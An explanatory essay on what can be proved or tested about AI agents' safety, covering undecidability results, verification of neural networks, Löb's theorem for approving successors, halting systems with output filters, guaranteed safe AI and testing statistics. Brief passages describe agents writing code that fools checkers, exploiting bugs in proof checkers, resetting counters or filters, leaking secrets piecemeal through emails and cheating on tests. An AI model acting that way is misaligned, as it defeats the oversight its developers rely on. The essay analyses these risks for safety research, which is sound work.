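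The third program, an example from *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026), is safe if and only if every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. This is Goldbach's conjecture, which was still open in November 2026, according to the paper. It has no exceptions below $4 \times 10^{18}$. If the conjecture is false, anyone who runs the program for long enough will see it delete the backups. If it is true, only a proof can show that the program is safe, however long it runs.

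A simple checker could approve any program that has no instruction for deleting files. It could run every other program for a million steps, reject those that delete the backups, and answer "cannot tell" about the rest. This checker is right about the first two programs and gives no verdict on the third. It never gives a wrong verdict, which Rice's theorem allows because it doesn't always give one. If someone proves Goldbach's conjecture, we can add the third program to the approved list.

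A checker that nearly always answered "cannot tell" would be useless, so it matters how often hard cases come up. Pérez-Acle examined all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions in a small programming language. Cautious methods of this kind settled whether the program was safe in 98.2% of cases and were never wrong. He also generated 2.2 million longer programs at random. Among those whose status he could establish, running each program for 128 steps revealed every unsafe one. Random programs are a poor guide to the software that people or AI systems write, but the results support his description of the obstacle as "adversarial rather than typical".

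### Programs that a rulebook leaves out

Pérez-Acle imagines a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. The gatekeeper has one set of rules for what is allowed and another for what is forbidden. Every verdict needs a certificate, which is finite evidence that a machine can check. For a program that deletes the backups, the certificate could be the number of steps the program takes to delete them.

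One set of rules can identify every unsafe program, since every violation eventually happens, but no set of rules can identify every safe program without also approving an unsafe one. For some other requirements, such as eventually answering every request, no set of rules can identify all the programs that comply, or all those that don't, without making mistakes. A thousand answers do not show that the next request will get one, and someone still waiting cannot tell whether an answer is coming. More generally, evidence can confirm that a program meets a requirement about its visible behaviour only if a finite record of that behaviour settles the matter. Such a record can show that a program asked for approval before its first change to a file, but not that it will never delete one.

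For any rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle can also construct a safe program that the rulebook doesn't certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and deletes the backups if it finds one. If the rulebook certified this program, the program would delete the backups, so the rulebook would have certified an unsafe program. The rulebook therefore never certifies it, so the search never ends and the program is safe. The program only needs to be slightly longer than the code that checks the rulebook's certificates.

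This argument itself proves that the program is safe, for anyone who knows that the rulebook makes no mistakes. We could add the program to a longer rulebook, which would then leave out some other program. Although every rulebook misses some safe program, any given safe program can be included in some rulebook. Pérez-Acle doesn't claim otherwise, and he says that his theorems do not make gatekeeping hopeless or show that AI agents already in use will fail.

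### Gumbau Mezquita's trade-off

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) reaches a stronger conclusion in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He defines an AGI as a system that can carry out any computation and rewrite itself without restriction, and argues that no method of checking such systems can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A sound checker never approves a bad system, a complete checker never rejects a good one, and a tractable checker finishes in a reasonable time, which here means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

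*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a similar trade-off between soundness, completeness and speed, and shows that a checker can have any two of them. An exhaustive search can be sound and complete but too slow. A checker that approves everything is complete and very fast, but useless. It is usually sensible to give up completeness, as a building inspector does by refusing a design that nobody can analyse, even if the building would have stood. The trade-off is therefore less alarming than it seems, as long as a sound checker can approve enough useful systems.

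Gumbau Mezquita's argument has four steps, each about a whole family of cases. The first step, Rice's theorem, is about all programs.

The second is Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. If a consistent set of axioms is strong enough for basic arithmetic, and a machine can check its proofs, then some statements can be neither proved nor refuted from those axioms. Gumbau Mezquita infers that whatever axioms a verifier uses, some safe systems can't be proved safe. This is true, but which systems they are depends on the axioms, and the theorem doesn't show that any particular AI system is one of them. The thermometer program is easy to prove safe from the same axioms.

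The third step is a theorem about finite structures, meaning finite collections of objects with relations between them. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can list exactly those statements of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. For any Turing machine, we can write a statement that describes a complete run, from first step to last, as a finite grid with a row for each moment and a column for each square of tape. Some finite grid fits this description if and only if the machine halts. If the machine never halts, the negation of the statement is true in every finite structure, so an algorithm that listed all such statements would eventually list it. We could then solve the halting problem by running the machine and the algorithm at the same time, and waiting until either the machine halts or the negation appears on the list.

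In 2025, Melo and colleagues proposed avoiding undecidability by building only AI systems that are guaranteed to halt. Gumbau Mezquita uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem to argue that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware configurations, which have no maximum size. He accepts that an exhaustive search can settle the question for any one configuration, but adds that a system that rewrites itself may move to a different one. Still, even a guarantee for every size can be easy to prove for some programs, such as the thermometer program, which is safe on any computer.

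The fourth step is that an exhaustive search may take too long. Gumbau Mezquita argues that checking even one fixed configuration is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Most computer scientists expect that some of these problems have no fast solution, though nobody has proved it. PSPACE-hardness describes how the work grows across a family of questions, so it doesn't apply to a single question about a single configuration. Here the family is every specification one could write in a rich logical language, and he notes that not all of them are hard to check.

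### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita then considers a system that repeatedly replaces itself with a new version, using an update rule that turns each program into its successor. He proves that if the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe and meets some technical conditions, no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the update will change its safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem again, because keeping the same safety status after the update is itself a semantic property that some programs have and others lack.

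He concludes that even if we know a program is safe now, no algorithm can tell whether it will be safe after the next update. In his view, only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate.

This does not follow, and his own example refutes it. In the example, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer to every input, and the update makes it answer only the input 0. Every updated program is therefore unsafe. If we know that a program is safe now, we can predict with certainty that the update will make it unsafe. Comparing the two versions is undecidable only because no algorithm can tell which programs were safe before the update.

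For some other update rules, the future of safe programs really is undecidable. Suppose the new version answers every input if the old version ever gives the answer 1, and otherwise answers none. No algorithm can tell, for every safe program, which will happen. But this result is again about all starting programs under a badly chosen rule, and developers can choose a better one, such as a rule that lets an update rewrite anything and then removes every instruction that deletes files. If no version can change this rule, every later version is safe for the same reason as the thermometer program, although what the versions compute may never stop changing. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem may not apply to restricted update rules, but says that such rules reduce the capacity for self-improvement.

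He also argues that a second AI cannot solve the problem by supervising the first. In his view, a supervisor able to judge an AGI must itself be an AGI that rewrites itself, so it would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. But he gives no good reason why the supervisor would have to rewrite itself. He rejects simpler supervisors because they could inspect only a finite sample of the system's behaviour. This is true of a supervisor that only watches outputs, but one that reads the thermometer program's code can learn something about everything it will ever do.

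Agarwal's second theorem, that no finite set of observations can certify good behaviour on infinitely many inputs, has the same limitation. In Agarwal's example, a program outputs 1 for every input above some threshold and counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Programs with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give the same output for every input outside the gap between those numbers, so tests outside the gap cannot distinguish them. But anyone can distinguish them by reading the threshold in the code. The theorem is a useful warning about testing, but it doesn't show that a verifier who can inspect the program must fail.

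### Großmann and Yao on alignment

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, lists many of these results to support the claim that nobody can solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with human values. But he describes them as worst-case results and says they do not imply that every restricted system or property is hard to verify. He uses them only to argue that no general procedure could certify alignment in open-ended conditions.

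Some of his other arguments do apply to a single system. People disagree about what it should do, so there may be no agreed specification to verify it against. Any guarantee about its effects also depends on an accurate model of the world. And a system that fails once in a million uses will fail about a thousand times in a billion uses. These seem to be better reasons than undecidability to doubt that we can verify a particular AI system.

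Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, goes further and calls perfect safety through machine learning "logically impossible". His main argument is that developers use machine learning because they cannot write down every rule they want a system to follow, but they would need the complete rules to produce the comprehensive examples that would teach it those rules. But people can often recognise an example without being able to state the rule. Someone can label photographs of cats without a definition that covers every cat, which is much of why machine learning is useful. The argument shows that examples may leave gaps, but not that every trained system must be unsafe.

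Yao also claims that verifying a system's safety is coNP-complete, which means that an unsafe input is easy to check once found, but there may be no fast way to show that none exists. He assumes that the systems can produce any pattern of answers on a large set of inputs, and that a safe system must not cause a catastrophe on any input. Under these assumptions, some systems may be very hard to check, but developers can still choose to use only systems they can check.

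### How hard is it to verify a neural network?

Real computers have finite memory, so any precise yes-or-no question about what they will do is decidable in principle. Agarwal accepts that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to deployed language models, which can take in only a limited amount of text and store numbers with limited precision. The theorem does apply to some idealised versions. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) proves that transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, can carry out any computation if there is no limit on how many intermediate steps they can write out.

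A decidable question may still take too long to answer. Pérez-Acle proves that even if we only ask what programs do in their first $T$ steps, a checker that is always right must take about $T$ steps on some of them. The proof resembles that of Lloyd's theorem about deciders, and uses a program that does the opposite of what the checker predicts. He wrote such a program for each of eight checkers, and only the checker that ran the program for the full $T$ steps was always right.

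Neural networks are usually harder to check than to run, because a single run covers only one input. A feed-forward network passes numbers through one or more layers of simple units. A common unit, called a ReLU, computes a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs and outputs $\max(0, z)$. A basic verification question is whether any allowed input makes the network produce a forbidden output. Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete. A "yes" is easy to check by running the network on the input in question, but finding such an input can be as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that the problem is this hard even for networks with one layer, and *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) shows that it is still this hard when every unit is a ReLU.

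The reason is that a network can contain a logic puzzle. Suppose the puzzle asks for a way to make each of $m$ conditions true, where a typical condition is "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$". Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The network can represent this condition as

$$1 - \max(0,\; c - a - b),$$

which is 1 if the condition is true and 0 if it is false. The inputs might also be fractions between 0 and 1, so for each variable $x$ the network adds

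$$\max(0,\; x - \tfrac12) + \max(0,\; \tfrac12 - x) - \tfrac12,$$

which is 0 if $x$ is 0 or 1, and negative for anything in between. The total can reach $m$ only if every variable is exactly 0 or 1 and every condition is true. So the network can output $m$ if and only if the puzzle has a solution, and a fast method that worked for every network would also solve every puzzle of this kind.

No such method exists unless P equals NP. Even if P and NP differ, the best method need not take exponentially long.

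The known results for transformers are worse. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simplified class in which each position in a text draws information from exactly one other position, instead of from a weighted average of many. Deciding whether one of these transformers accepts any text at all is like deciding whether any input could trigger a forbidden action. This problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case the memory it requires grows exponentially with the size of the transformer. No general method can therefore be fast, even if P = NP.

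The proof relies on small transformers that can check extremely long counts. For every $n$, the researchers construct a fairly small transformer whose shortest accepted text has at least $2^{2^n}$ symbols. For $n = 10$, this number has 309 digits, so no real model could read such a text. Limiting the length of the text makes the problem easier, but it remains hard. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) proves that, when input length is limited, deciding whether a transformer with just two attention layers never produces a given output is coNP-complete. The same paper cites a proof by Sälzer and colleagues that, without such a limit, questions of this kind are undecidable for a class of two-layer transformers.

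### What worst-case hardness means for one network

All these results say that no fast method works for every network in some class. They do not say that a given network is hard to verify. Suppose a network has two inputs, $x$ and $y$, each between 0 and 1, and outputs

$$3\max(0, x) + 2\max(0, y).$$

A checker that tracks only the smallest and largest value of each unit will find almost immediately that the output never exceeds 5. This method is sound and fast but incomplete. If two units compute the same value and the network subtracts one from the other, the output is always 0, but the checker may establish only that it lies between $-1$ and 1. Better tools track some of the relations between units. Bergsträßer and colleagues report substantial practical progress with feed-forward networks, but say transformers are still largely beyond the reach of such tools.

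The undecidability theorems don't show that a particular language model is impossible to verify, but they give little reason for optimism about verifying it. The model's size is one obstacle, and another is that "harmful," unlike "the output exceeds 5," has no precise definition that a checker could use.

Worst cases also matter more when someone is looking for them. An author who knows how a checker works can try to write a program that it misjudges, and a capable AI agent that writes its own code could do the same. A sound checker would respond with "cannot tell" or a refusal, which might be inconvenient but would not approve anything dangerous. A checker that is merely right about most ordinary programs offers no such protection. (Developers can also avoid judging whole programs in advance. As McCann (2026) notes in *The Two Boundaries*, Rice's theorem does not prevent a gatekeeper from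 checking each action that a program asks to perform.)

### An unpredictable program with a guaranteed range

The cart on its rail showed that a proof can cover quantum events that nobody can predict. A short program can do the same for other kinds of unpredictability. This one sets the temperature of a room, in degrees Celsius:

```
every minute:
    x = the next number from S
    set the temperature to min(20, max(10, x))
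```

For any $x$, $\max(10, x)$ is at least 10, so the smaller of that number and 20 lies between 10 and 20. The program therefore never chooses a setting outside this range.

The two-line proof makes no assumption about how $S$ chooses its numbers. For example, $S$ could use a quantum device, run Rule 30 from a secret starting row, or read a public forecast of the next setting and choose a different one. It could also run another program in the background, supplying 10 until that program halts and 20 from then on. No algorithm can then tell, for every background program, whether the room will ever be set to 20 degrees, but the proof still holds.

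Unpredictability therefore prevents us from verifying a property only when that property is a detailed prediction or depends on one. For example, nobody can verify that the setting will be 15 degrees at noon tomorrow without predicting what $S$ will do. The proof also does not show that the room will be warm when someone is at home, or that $S$ will keep supplying numbers.

Verification can also fail where prediction succeeds. If the program that tests Goldbach's conjecture checks a billion even numbers a second, it will need more than 60 years to get through those that mathematicians have already checked. We can predict that it won't touch the backups during that time, but nobody can yet prove that it is safe.

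## What can be guaranteed about an agent whose actions cannot be predicted?

The program that sets a room's temperature keeps every setting between 10 and 20 degrees because one line of its code enforces those limits, wherever the numbers come from. We can also be fairly sure that a strong chess player who wants to win will beat a beginner, but that confidence comes from knowing the player's skill and goal, since the rules of chess allow bad moves.

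The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this mixture of doubt about the moves and confidence about the result "Vingean uncertainty". The name comes from the novelist Vernor Vinge, whose editor turned down a story about a person with amplified intelligence on the grounds that nobody could write it. The standard example, in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. If its programmers could have predicted its every move, they could have played as well as it did by making those moves themselves. They gave up that ability when they built a machine that played better than they did, but they still knew that it would try to win. (Anyone with a copy of the program could run it, of course. The argument is about people who have to rely on their own understanding of chess.)

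### Predicting the result of a chess game

The rating system that Arpad Elo designed for chess turns this confidence into a number. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0. If players $A$ and $B$ have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, then $A$'s expected score per game is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

A grandmaster rated 2,500 who plays a club player rated 1,700 has an 800-point advantage and an expected score of $1/(1 + 10^{-2})$, or about 0.99 per game. Over a hundred games, the grandmaster should lose about one point. With a gap of 400 points the expected score is 0.91, and with no gap it is 0.5.

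The formula uses only the two ratings. The club player might guess the grandmaster's next move correctly 40% of the time. If the guesses are independent, the chance of guessing 40 moves in a row correctly is less than one in a quadrillion.

An expected score of 0.99 is a forecast, not a guarantee, and it assumes that both players are trying to win. If the grandmaster has taken a bribe to lose, the ratings predict the wrong winner, and the grandmaster's skill makes the deliberate loss easier to disguise. An observer who knows that an agent is capable but doesn't know what it wants can therefore expect it to achieve its goal, but can't predict what the outcome will be.

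Arbital uses an imaginary player called RandomBlue to show that predictions of the moves don't contain this knowledge. At each turn, an observer estimates the probability of each move Deep Blue could make, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but the observer expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to blunder sooner or later. A surprising move from Deep Blue is a bad sign for its opponent, because its search has probably found something the observer missed, while a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a mistake.

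Deep Blue's programmers knew its aim because they had written it into the program. Nobody writes the aims of a trained neural network into it, and the network may have acquired a different aim from the one its developers rewarded. An observer can still predict something about the means it will use. Someone who found metal pipes and superconducting cables in an alien machine could guess that they carried fluids and electricity efficiently without knowing what the machine was for. But when deciding whether to switch the machine on, knowing its purpose matters more than knowing how its parts work.

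### Approving a successor

An agent that designs a more capable agent, or rewrites its own code to become more capable, is in the same position as Deep Blue's programmers. It has to approve the new agent without knowing exactly what the new agent will do, as Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out. In *Vingean reflection*, Yudkowsky gives that name to reasoning about an agent under this constraint, including one's own future self.

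Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, compare a military drone with an artificial general who runs a whole war. Existing methods might prove that the drone obeys its rules of engagement. The general has far more freedom to come up with strategies that its designers never considered, so a proof would have to cover strategies that nobody can list. It would need to have the form

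$$\text{for every action } a:\quad \text{if the successor does } a, \text{ then } a \text{ is safe},$$

without naming any particular action. The proof about the room's temperature has this form, since it covers every setting and predicts none.

A difficulty arises if the successor chooses its actions by reasoning. Suppose that an agent acts only when it can prove, from a set of axioms $T$, that the action is safe. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. Write $\Box\varphi$ for "there is a proof of $\varphi$ from $T$". The successor does $a$ only if $\Box\,\text{Safe}(a)$, so to approve the successor, the first agent would naturally try to prove, for every action $a$,

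$$\Box\,\text{Safe}(a) \rightarrow \text{Safe}(a).$$

The formula above means only that whatever $T$ proves to be safe is safe, but an agent that could prove it for every action could also prove that every action is safe, including deleting the backups. This follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) states that, in ordinary arithmetic, if the axioms prove $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, then they already prove $\varphi$.

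The proof of Löb's theorem starts by assuming that $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$. Using Gödel's methods, we can build a sentence $\psi$ that means "if $T$ proves $\psi$, then $\varphi$".

1. Suppose $T$ proves $\psi$. Then $T$ proves "if $T$ proves $\psi$, then $\varphi$". It also proves that it proves $\psi$, because checking a proof is mechanical. So $T$ proves $\varphi$.
2. $T$ can carry out step 1 itself, so it proves $\Box\psi \rightarrow \Box\varphi$. Together with the assumption, this gives $\Box\psi \rightarrow \varphi$.
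3. But $\Box\psi \rightarrow \varphi$ is just what $\psi$ says, so $T$ proves $\psi$. By step 1, it then proves $\varphi$.

The theorem shows that an agent can't use its axioms to give blanket approval to another agent that reasons from the same axioms. The axioms may still be reliable, and people outside the system may have every reason to trust them.

### Ways round Löb's theorem

An agent can approve a successor that uses weaker axioms, since a stronger system can often prove that a weaker one makes no mistakes. The successor then has to give its own successor still weaker axioms, so an agent that improved itself repeatedly would lose some reasoning power each time. Soares and Fallenstein report other partial solutions in simplified models. They also hoped to replace proof with probability, but early attempts ran into many of the same obstacles.

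A more recent result uses probability successfully, at least in theory. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) consider an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected value and can force its future self to respond to some situation in a particular way. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers to do this. The agent needs to know only that its future self will use the same method of choosing, not what it will choose.

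The paper that proves the theorem acknowledges that its assumptions are strong. Each self-modification can change only one response. The agent must also estimate the value of its future choice as well as if it already knew the choice, which the paper compares to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. The theorem is about whether an agent will keep its way of making decisions, which is good news only if its decisions were good to begin with. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), a consistent formal system still cannot fully certify a successor.

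Löb's theorem matters less if the first agent doesn't rely on the successor's reasoning. The proof can instead cover a filter on the successor's commands, like the update rule that removes every instruction to delete files, and it then holds however the successor reasons.

Developers who let AI agents modify themselves usually rely on something more modest, an automated gate that accepts a change if it seems to be an improvement. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) use a diagonal argument to prove that no gate can accept all real improvements and nothing else. They also warn that, although a gate can be perfectly accurate when it measures a limited score on a limited number of proposals, a series of changes can raise that score every time while the agent gets steadily worse. Suppose the gate tests ten tasks out of a thousand, and each change makes the agent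 succeed at one more of the ten but fail at two more of the others. After five changes, the agent passes five more tests but can do five fewer tasks overall.

### Building from parts with proven properties

No algorithm can judge the safety of every program, so one option is to use only programs whose construction makes them safe. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes starting with a finite set of components proven to have some property, and combining them only in ways that preserve it. Any system built this way also has the property, so nobody needs to analyse it from scratch.

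Melo and colleagues' main example is the property of always halting. One layer of an ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic and stops, so a stack of layers also stops. A language model adds a loop, because it generates text piece by piece until it produces an end marker, which might never come. Developers therefore cap the number of pieces. An agent puts another loop around the model, so Melo and colleagues add a counter that forces the whole system into a final state when the count reaches a limit.

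A system that always halts can have a filter on its output. Let $M(i)$ be the system's output for input $i$, and let a "judge" $J(i,o)$ be 1 if output $o$ is acceptable for that input and 0 if it is not. Choose some fallback output $o^+$ that the judge always accepts, such as a polite refusal. The filtered system is

$$F(i) = \begin{cases} M(i) & \text{if } J(i, M(i)) = 1,\\ o^+ & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

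Whatever $M$ does, every output of $F$ passes the judge. Halting matters because without it the filter would wait forever for an output.

However, a program that halts can still be unsafe, for example if it deletes the backups before stopping. Melo and colleagues accept this and claim only that halting makes questions about safety decidable. Even that requires a limit on the inputs. For example, a program could take an even number above 2 and delete the backups if the number is not the sum of two primes. It would halt on every input, but deciding whether it is safe on all of them would again mean settling Goldbach's conjecture. The networks in their example have inputs of a fixed length, so someone could in principle check every input, although there would usually be far too many to check in practice.

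They also suggest giving the agent a reward that shrinks over time, so that it eventually does better by stopping. This is much weaker than the counter, because the agent will stop only if it pursues that reward, which is one of the things people want to verify. A counter works whatever the agent pursues, provided the agent can't reset it. If the agent can rewrite itself, as Gumbau Mezquita supposes, both the counter and the filter need to be somewhere it can't change.

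Melo and colleagues say the main practical difficulty is defining the judge. A judge that looks at one output at a time may also miss harm that builds up over several. For example, an agent could reveal a six-digit code by sending six harmless-looking emails with one digit in each. The fallback also has to be safe. This is easy for a chatbot, which can refuse to answer, but harder for a car on a motorway, where stopping suddenly may be the most dangerous option.

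### The Riemann hypothesis in Lean

A mathematical proof can be reliably checked even if nobody could have predicted it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. This conjecture from 1859 is about where a function closely connected with the prime numbers equals zero. The proof was 17 million lines long, in a language called Lean. Nobody could have predicted those lines, since anyone who could would already have had a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

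They could do this because a Lean proof is a formal proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, usually with a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The checker only has to test whether each step follows from earlier ones, while someone looking for a proof has to choose which step to take. If there are ten plausible steps at each of a hundred stages, there are $10^{100}$ sequences to consider, but checking one of them takes only a hundred small tests. (Whether finding must be harder than checking in general is, roughly, the open P versus NP question.) *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checker processed the full exported proof in under 28 minutes.

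Checking the proof didn't require understanding its ideas either. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, links to a 265-page guide for human readers, dated two days after the announcement. His own computer checks of the Lean proof had already finished without errors by that date, when the guide was still a draft that relied on thirteen statements it did not prove outright.

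This guarantee depends on the checker. In 2026, AI models became very good at finding bugs, and they found several in Lean's core program and its rivals. Some people feared that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of doing the mathematics, although Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says he has not seen an agent try this without being asked to. In response, he wrote a checker, con-leche, that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false result. The Lean community ran several checkers, including con-leche, on an inert copy of the Riemann proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

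Con-leche's own proof assumes standard set theory. Some outside assumption of this kind is unavoidable because of the same limits that stop an agent from approving a successor that reasons exactly as it does. Mathematicians have relied on set theory for a century, so assuming it seems a minor concession.

### Proving the right statement

A checker shows that a proof establishes a particular statement, and people can get the statement wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a neat example. Fermat's Last Theorem seems easy to write down: for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n \geq 3$,

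$$a^n + b^n \neq c^n.$$

In Lean, however, 0 is a natural number, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false. A checker would rightly accept a one-line disproof, but that disproof would have no bearing on Fermat's theorem.

Subtler gaps are common. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One of these papers claims to prove a 1960 conjecture in full generality, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries. The formal statement of the classification theorem for finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to Xena, no one is known to claim to have carefully checked the hardest of them.

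The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually good case because people had settled on a formal statement before anyone had a proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published it more than a year earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, and experts had examined it. The community then used two separate tools to confirm that Alpöge's library proved exactly that statement, so Claude could not have made its task easier by changing it.

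The same approach can work for an AI agent that writes software. The agent can submit each program with a proof that it meets a specification, and a checker can reject any program whose proof fails. Levine describes how this could still go wrong if a tool correctly proves something weaker than the user intended. But most actions don't come with anything like a proof. Whether it is safe to send an email or mix two chemicals depends on what happens afterwards, so a checker would need some description of the world.

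### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a family of proposals that supply this description. Each has a world model, which describes how actions affect the world, a specification, which says what must not happen, and a verifier, which produces a proof that the agent meets the specification in the world model. A typical guarantee might say that if an agent follows policy $\pi$, then

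$$\Pr(\text{harm} \mid \pi, w) \leq \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } w \in W,$$

where $W$ is the set of worlds that the model considers possible and $\varepsilon$ is a very small number.

Suppose an AI system that nobody can predict drives a robot around a warehouse at up to 2 metres per second. A simple separate device brakes whenever it detects an obstacle within a certain distance. The device takes half a second to react, and the brakes then slow the robot by 2 metres per second every second. At speed $v$, with reaction time $t$ and deceleration $b$, the stopping distance is

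$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2b} = 2 \times 0.5 + \frac{2^2}{2 \times 2} = 2 \text{ metres}.$$

If the device detects every obstacle at a little over 2 metres, the robot will never hit a stationary one. The proof makes no assumptions about the AI system, which may choose any route for any reason.

By 2026, people had built many of the parts these proposals need, but no one seems to have produced a complete guarantee of this kind for a general-purpose agent acting in the physical world. The biggest advance has been in writing formal proofs, which used to take so much expert labour that it was hard to imagine proving anything about a complicated system. A lack of people to write long proofs is no longer the main obstacle. In 2026, Alpöge's proof had 17 million lines, and Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had 13 million.

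### How large a network can current tools verify?

The warehouse proof avoids analyzing the neural network. A guarantee that depends on what a network will do requires verifying the network, and the tools for this are much more limited.

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of an experimental system that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. The system used 45 small neural networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLU units. One property concerned the advice to do nothing when another aircraft was far away and much slower. Verification tools have improved much since then. The well-known tool α,β-CROWN can handle some image-recognition networks with millions of parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training.

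These larger results usually cover only a small region of possible inputs. A tool might prove, for example, that no slight change in the brightness of the pixels will make the network misclassify one particular photograph of a stop sign. That proof does not cover other photographs of stop signs. Large language models are difficult to verify because they have many billions of parameters, the transformer architecture is itself hard to verify, and harm is hard to define.

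### When the model or the specification is wrong

The main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that its proofs apply to a model of the world, which can differ from the real world, where harm happens. If the warehouse floor is wet and the brakes are only half as effective, the robot needs 3 metres to stop and hits whatever is 2 metres away, even though the proof was correct for a dry floor. Levine gives a similar example, in which a pizza drone with a harmless goal puts the pizza down in traffic because its map mislabels a motorway as the delivery address.

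The specification can be wrong too. "Never hit a stationary obstacle" doesn't forbid the robot from blocking a fire exit. People can think of most such gaps when a robot has few abilities. This is much harder when an agent can write code, spend money and persuade people, because nobody has a complete list of the harms it could cause.

A capable agent also makes gaps in the model more dangerous, because it may find and use them. Soares and Fallenstein describe an experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm found a design that used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio aerial and amplified signals from nearby computers. It would not have found this design in a simulation that included only the features that seemed relevant, and a proof based on that simulation would not have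 ruled the design out.

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI reply that the model doesn't have to be exact, as long as it allows for enough possibilities. In the warehouse, the model could allow for floors so wet that the brakes are only half as effective, and for people walking towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second. In the worst case, the robot takes 2.5 seconds and 3 metres to stop, while someone walks 3.75 metres towards it. A device that brakes whenever anyone is within 6.75 metres keeps them safe in every world that the model allows. However, the robot will hardly move in a busy warehouse.

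They also say that a specification doesn't have to capture everything people value. It can rule out a few catastrophes and leave the rest to other methods. Because the assumptions are written down, critics can examine them, which they can't do with a developer's general feeling that a system is safe.

This reply is convincing for systems with a narrow range of actions in surroundings that engineers understand well, but much less so for an agent that can do almost anything a person can do with a computer. If the engineers' model included every way that people might react to a message, they would probably have to forbid the agent from sending any.

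Finally, the system can watch for signs that its model is wrong. If the robot brakes more slowly than the model allows, a monitor can switch it off before the next journey. This works only if the first sign of trouble comes before serious harm and a safe fallback exists. A warehouse robot can stop safely almost anywhere, but an aircraft in flight cannot, and an agent that has emailed a company's secrets to a rival cannot take them back.

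## What can testing an agent's behaviour establish?

Nobody has a proof that covers everything a general-purpose AI agent might do, so developers rely mainly on tests. They can estimate the failure rate by counting failures in a sample of tasks, even if they can't predict any single run. But they can't rule out rare failures without an enormous number of tests, and the estimate applies outside the tests only if the agent behaves the same way there.

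### Ten thousand tests without a failure

Suppose an agent fails in a fraction $p$ of its runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that it passes all of $n$ tests is then $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is large, a clean record would be a surprising piece of luck. Statisticians usually draw the line at a 5% chance, so the largest failure rate that still fits a clean record satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

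For small $p$, the logarithm of $1-p$ is very close to $-p$, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the agent's failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests are also compatible with about 300,000 failures in a billion uses. Lowering the bound to one failure in a billion uses would take about three billion tests without a failure.

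The tests are often less independent than they look. If a tester produces 10,000 prompts by changing the names in 100 templates, and the agent handles every version of a template the same way, there are effectively only 100 tests, and the bound is 3%.

The tester also has to notice the failures. If a grader catches only 60% of them, the upper bound rises from $3/n$ to $3/(0.6n) = 5/n$. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) met this problem when it measured how often models try to cheat in its tests. It checked its automated monitor against examples of cheating that people had identified by hand, but still describes the resulting rates as lower bounds.

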